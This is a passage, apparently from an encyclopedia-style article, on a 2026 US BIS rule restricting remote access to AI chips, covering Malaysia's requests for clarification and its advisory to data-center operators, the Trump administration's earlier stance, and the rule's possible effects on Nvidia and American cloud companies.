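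The minister also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to operators that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington had officially informed it of the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and the related companies, Malaysia began preparing an advisory for operators (Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026)). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes a call for clearer guidance and support for companies that need licenses.

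The rule departed from the Trump administration's earlier position. The administration had resisted new restrictions on foreign access to American AI technology and had called the AI Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally lobbied the president to loosen limits on chip sales to China. Huang stepped down in November 2026, shortly before BIS announced the rule.

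Neither Nvidia nor any large American cloud company is known to have taken a public position on the rule itself. Nvidia could lose sales to operators that served Chinese customers. American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers at their foreign sites, but they gain an advantage over local competitors in the five countries. BIS put the rule into effect before taking comments, so formal objections may still come. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on many industries.
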